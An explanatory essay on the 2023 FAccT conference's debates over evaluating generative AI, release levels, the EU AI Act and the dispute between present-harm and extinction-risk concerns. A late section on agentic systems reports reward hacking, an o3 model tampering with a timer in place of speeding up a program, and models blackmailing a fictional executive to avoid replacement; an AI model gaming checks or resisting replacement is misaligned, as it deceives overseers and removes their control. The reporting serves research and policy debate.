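Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, Zeerak Talat of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford and DeepMind led the CRAFT workshop "Assessing the Impacts of Generative AI Systems Across Modalities and Society". Modalities are types of content, such as text, images, audio and video. The workshop's plan was to separate what can be tested before anyone uses a model from what can't, which is one option when nobody knows how people will use the model.

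The organizers distinguished tests of a base system, meaning a model without a fixed application, from tests of its effects on society. For instance, researchers can measure stereotypes in generated images from the model's output, but they have to study illustrators to learn whether an image generator reduces their incomes. Participants were to add to a draft framework and to an open-source collection of tests. The organizers also planned to discuss why developers do or don't carry out such tests, and whether the tests change anything.

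Solaiman, Talat and a large group of colleagues had posted the first version of the framework a few days earlier, as *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). It has two parts:

- **Base system:** stereotypes and representational harms; cultural values and sensitive content; unequal performance; privacy; financial costs; environmental costs; and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.
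- **Society:** trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

For the base system, the framework describes existing tests and their limits. It sets no pass mark, so it is more a list of what an audit should cover than a standard. The second part, on effects on society, is less precise because these effects take longer to appear and have many causes besides the model.

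The project continued after Chicago with a workshop on "evaluating evaluations" at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, and some of the researchers involved now work together as the EvalEval Coalition. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, used the base-system categories to review 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 later evaluations. Developers' reporting was thin, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and unequal performance better, but they could not find out what a company had paid its data workers or where its training data came from.

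### Six levels of release

How much an outsider can test a model depends largely on how its developer releases it. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), presented in the session on risks and policy of generative models, replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of release. As release becomes more open, the developer loses control over misuse, while more people can examine the model and bring their own perspectives to it. The examples below are Solaiman's.

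| Level | What outsiders get | Main gain | Main loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer publishes | Tight control over misuse | Nobody outside can check the developer's claims | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More access, or larger versions, over time | Time to watch for misuse | Outside research starts late | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | A website or app | The developer can filter and monitor use | Large or technical tests are difficult | Midjourney |
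| Cloud or API | A connection for other software | Researchers can automate tests | The developer still controls the version and the terms | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Researchers can keep and inspect a fixed copy | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model | OPT (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | Researchers can study how training shaped the model | The developer has the least control | BLOOM (BigScience) |

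GPT-4 belongs at the hosted and API levels because OpenAI offered it through ChatGPT and to software developers. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training data. It removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, so nobody can now repeat a 2023 test of that product. Mistral Large 4 belongs at the downloadable level because the French company Mistral released its weights in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

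An auditor can keep a copy of Large 4, but running it is difficult. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so an auditor would need 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to load them. Few universities could spare these for long. Solaiman had already called for more resources for researchers outside the large companies, and *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman and colleagues, treats the cost and difficulty of using a model as separate from whether its developer has released it.

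### Who should carry the legal duties?

A model with no fixed use is a problem for lawyers as well as auditors, because lawyers have to decide who is responsible for it. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer distinguish five roles. If a software company builds an advertising tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the software company is the deployer. An agency that writes advertisements with the tool is a professional user, and someone who uses it for a birthday poem is a non-professional user. People who read the advertisements are recipients.

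Hacker and colleagues objected to the draft AI Act that EU governments had agreed on in December 2022. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Under the draft, a general-purpose system that could serve such a use would fall under these rules. Its developer would then have to assess and reduce the risks of using it for hiring, lending, marking exams and many other purposes, even if no customer planned any of them. A developer could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith, but that is hard to do credibly for a model that can be used for almost anything. The three lawyers expected the costs to favour the largest companies.

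"Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models" proposed three layers of regulation: minimum duties for all such models, stricter duties only for high-risk uses, and a duty on companies along the supply chain to share the information others need to comply. To protect trade secrets, it suggested borrowing from American pre-trial procedure, in which a court can order a company to hand over documents but restrict who sees them. It also proposed extending the EU's content moderation rules to generative models, so that users could report illegal output and developers would have to respond.

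The final Act came into force in August 2024 and follows some of this advice.

| Proposal by Hacker and colleagues | The Act in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers report where training data came from | Developers publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy |
| High-risk duties follow the actual use | Largely the same, but the most capable models have extra duties whatever their use |
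| Companies along the chain share information | Developers give documentation to companies that build on their models |
| Professional users disclose AI-generated content | Deployers disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
| Users can report illegal output, and developers must act | No equivalent in the Act |

The EU AI Act departs most clearly from Hacker and colleagues' proposal in its extra duties for models with "systemic risk". They had wanted the law to concentrate on applications rather than the pre-trained model. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Hacker and colleagues' argument works well for discrimination in hiring, where the employer's choices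 matter a great deal, but less well for a model that helps people attack computer networks, since the attacker won't comply with a deployer's duties.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This partly solves the access problem for regulators, but the Act gives academics and journalists no such right. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

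*AI Regulation Is (not) All You Need* (2023), by Laura Lucaj, Patrick van der Smagt and Djalel Benbouzid, stressed that the processes and tools for putting legal requirements into practice were only beginning to develop, whereas the conference's public statement claimed that policy tools already exist. Companies need these processes and tools throughout a system's life, from design to use. The two measurements of Llama-2's refusals illustrate the need. If a law required a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer would still need to know how to measure refusals, which prompts to use, and what score is good enough.

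Companies might not develop these practices without legal pressure. Developers interviewed for the 2025 review of social impact evaluations said that disclosures about matters such as data and labour often got low priority unless they helped to sell a product or a regulator required them.

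## The FAccT statement and the dispute over existential risk

In the spring of 2023, researchers argued publicly, largely through open letters and statements, about which AI harms lawmakers should tackle first. FAccT added its own statement in June.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but also whether machines should spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs. They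 wanted new regulators, outside audits, watermarks for AI-generated content and legal liability for harm.

The first work cited in the notes to the letter calling for an AI pause is the 2021 FAccT paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with a number of its recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and drew attention to imaginary digital minds. According to the summary of their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, the harms come from people and companies that deploy automated systems, and regulation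 should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Mitchell made the more practical objection, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She also thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation. The two groups wanted some of the same laws but disagreed about which harms to fear and who was to blame for them.

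In the second text, a single sentence published on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement includes no present harms or policy proposals, although the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

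### What FAccT's statement claims

FAccT's "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" came out about two weeks later. The conference's executive committee issued it: Carlos Castillo, Alexandra Chouldechova, Maria De-Arteaga, Michael Ekstrand and Seth Lazar. Other members of the community then added their names. The text, on FAccT's website, is five sentences long. It welcomes "the growing calls" for AI that protects public interests and fundamental rights, and then makes three claims:

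- FAccT's research has long anticipated harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", from algorithms that wrongly deny people health care to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation.
- The same research shows how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems, so useful tools already exist.
- Policymakers should "fully deploy them".

The first claim is fair for language models, given the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the 2022 taxonomy of risks. But "all levels" of capability is an overstatement, because few FAccT papers had considered systems much more capable than those already in use.

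The second claim is harder to defend. Audits and evaluation frameworks existed, but Laura Lucaj, who signed the statement, had stressed in her paper how new the tools for applying AI law were. She may have seen no conflict, since the statement claims only that there are tools "to help".

The third claim gives policymakers little to act on. The committee named no tool, law, agency or deadline, whereas the pause letter had called for a six-month pause. The FAccT statement also doesn't mention extinction, loss of control, any pause, or the companies that build the models. It omits data workers and artists too, although both groups spoke in Chicago and two of the artists, Eva Toorenent and Jessica Cheng, signed it.

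### Did it oppose concern about extinction?

VentureBeat reported over 150 signatories during the conference, and FAccT's page now puts the number at more than 250. The list has a few duplicates and some names without an affiliation. Signatories didn't have to attend the conference, so the total doesn't show what share of attendees agreed.

VentureBeat accurately contrasted the statement, which focuses on current harms, with the two earlier texts. The statement does not reject concern about extinction, though some signatories did. Gebru, who signed, had called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, has also criticized the focus on existential risk.

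But the list also includes Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who wrote a research agenda on existential safety together in 2020, and Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people could control a superintelligent system. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk signed too. At least one signatory, Krueger, is also listed on a copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

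He could do so without contradicting himself, because the FAccT statement does not deny that AI might cause extinction and the May statement does not deny present harms. The two texts did compete for policymakers' attention, and none of the FAccT statement's requests are specifically about extinction. The FAccT statement is best read as a bid for that attention by people who disagreed about the long-term danger.

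### What people said in Chicago

Alondra Nelson, who gave the opening keynote, also signed the statement. ACM FAccT lists her talk with a biography but no title or abstract, and no recording or transcript seems to be public. Her best-documented remark from that week is a tweet she posted after sharing the statement. She wrote that the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which she belonged to, agreed that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

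The group had an unusual mix of members. The undated member list on the Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* page includes Hendrycks, Krueger and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of research on existential risk. It also includes Solon Barocas, who co-founded the workshop that became FAccT, and Deborah Raji, known for her audits of facial recognition. On the day of Nelson's keynote, the group sent the US government recommendations on how to evaluate AI systems and give outsiders access to them. Members with different views on extinction risk evidently supported these recommendations.

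Two other sessions gave attendees a chance to argue about the direction of the field. "Theories of Change in Responsible AI", on 14 June, was a CRAFT session whose organizers included Ekstrand, a member of the committee behind the statement. ACM FAccT's description lists disagreements over whether to dismantle harmful technologies or make them fairer, whether to seek radical or gradual change, and whether anyone can do responsible AI work inside the technology industry. The description doesn't list extinction among them. The general chairs also hosted an hour-long town hall on the final afternoon. FAccT's website doesn't record what anyone said at either event.

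Kristian Hammond, a Northwestern computer scientist who attended, told Northwestern Engineering that the conference as a whole had become "much more focused on how to operationalize safety". Hammond directs a centre for the safety of machine intelligence, so he had reason to welcome this. He was talking about technologies that already cause harm, not the existential risk that concerned the signatories of the May statement.

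### Systems that act on their own

One paper in Chicago connected the two sets of concerns directly. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote about software that pursues goals with less and less human direction. They didn't draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they identified four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

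- **Underspecification:** how far it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

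A more agentic system could produce a literature review given only the topic, whereas a researcher using a search engine has to type the queries, pick and read the papers, and write the summary. Chan and colleagues didn't count a factory robot as an agent, even if it can run for weeks without an operator, because it only ever makes its product. Their definition doesn't involve consciousness. Developers are still responsible for what an agentic system does, just as an employer can be liable for what an employee does.

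They expected some harms to be slow and spread across society. A rent-setting algorithm may already have helped raise rents across the United States, and a recommendation system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users want. People might also gradually hand over decisions such as tax policy until nobody could explain or control the results, or power might become concentrated among a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors.

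Other harms would be unexpected. A program trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* drove in circles collecting points and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it could do serious damage in finance or health care. Systems might also pursue money or influence because these help with almost any goal. Chan and colleagues cited an experiment in which a language model expressed such goals more often after more reward-based training, known as reinforcement learning. They cautioned that a model can express a goal without pursuing it.

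Chan and colleagues treated reward hacking and the pursuit of influence, standard subjects in AI safety, as parts of the same problem as concentrated power and audits, standard subjects at FAccT. They suggested a similar mix of remedies: small trials and simulations before release, limits on computing power, and possibly a ban on highly agentic systems in fields such as energy, the military and criminal justice. There were also personal links between the two fields. Krueger was one of the 22 authors, Lazar commented on the work, and Chan had funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

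One objection is that forecasts like this weaken the case for stopping more agentic AI by making it look inevitable. Chan and colleagues replied that a person can campaign for a ban and still study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They accepted that such work could add to the sense of inevitability but trusted careful wording to prevent this, which seems optimistic.

Chan and colleagues' main forecast was that profit, military rivalry, prestige and weak regulation would lead companies to build and deploy more agentic systems despite the technical obstacles. That has held up well. Their examples in 2023 included AutoGPT, an experimental program that chained together calls to GPT-4. By 2026 agents were in wide use, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how software developers supervise theirs. If anything, the forecast was too cautious, since they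 had declined to predict that systems that were much more agentic would arrive soon.

Evidence for some of the harms has also improved. In 2025 the evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with a timer instead of making a program faster, the same kind of failure as in the boat race. In an Anthropic experiment the same year, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Blackmail goes beyond expressing a goal, though the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options. It is much harder to tell whether agents have shifted power away from the public, because AI companies also gain power from products that aren't agentic.

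### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru's objection is a version of what philosophers now call the distraction argument. *Nature* made a similar case in an editorial later in June 2023, calling for an end to talk of "AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument like this:

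1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

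The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to attack those. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. They argue that ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment and the worry. Executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. Companies still respond to present faults. For example, Google took Gemini's image generation offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

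They also question the second premise, because attention to one risk need not come at the expense of another. They accept that there can be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

These replies show that the distraction argument lacks proof, but they don't refute it. Politicians who pass laws on deepfakes might have passed more if nobody had talked about extinction. Newsom is also an odd test case, since he resisted the talk that was supposed to distract him. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.) In its reply to *Nature*, *Big bang, low bar* instead argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to keep discussing extinction even if doing so distracts from other problems, but it doesn't show how large the distraction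 is.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the effect occurs in individual people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were and how much impact they would have.

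The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 count as statistically significant by convention.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
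| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that discussing existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would have less impact. The larger third study did not reproduce this. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

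This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It doesn't cover years of such headlines, and the public doesn't allocate research grants or schedule parliamentary hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point too, and notes that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues see a "visibility gap" around documented harms in influential policy agendas. The distraction argument may still hold for institutions, but testing it would require tracing budgets and legislators' time.

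Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that public concern about AI rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Extinction may therefore not be a very effective subject for campaigners, and people who worry mainly about it have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### The argument over "AI safety"

A month after the conference, Lazar and Nelson raised the institutional question in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The cuts fit the distraction argument, although companies might have made them anyway to save money.

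Lazar and Nelson argued that purely technical research couldn't deal with current or future dangers, because these depend on the institutions and people around a system. They didn't ask anyone to stop working on future dangers. Nelson later developed their argument in an Oxford lecture. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she thought "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, was too narrow and needed a "thicker" understanding of social context.

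Critics thought this made the word "safety" too broad. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to group the survival of civilization with the diversity of AI-generated images. He has a point about priorities, since a regulator with one budget has to know which problem to fund. But Lazar and Nelson's claim was about method. A laboratory under commercial pressure might release a dangerous model even if its technical research is good.

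The two communities did start working together. In November 2023 Lazar co-organized a two-day meeting at Stanford for researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged past conflict between the groups but found "significant overlap" in what they wanted. Krueger was again a co-author.

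Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the Chicago program chairs and another signatory of the FAccT statement, went further and questioned the division between present harms and existential risk. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) she distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a related argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites.

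If Kasirzadeh is right, some FAccT research is already research on existential risk. Her account also doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it avoids criticism like that in El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which challenges each step from an "intelligence explosion" to superintelligence to human extinction. The drawback is that almost any serious harm could contribute to an eventual collapse. A regulator would still need a way to tell which harms are pushing a society towards collapse and which threaten only the people they affect.
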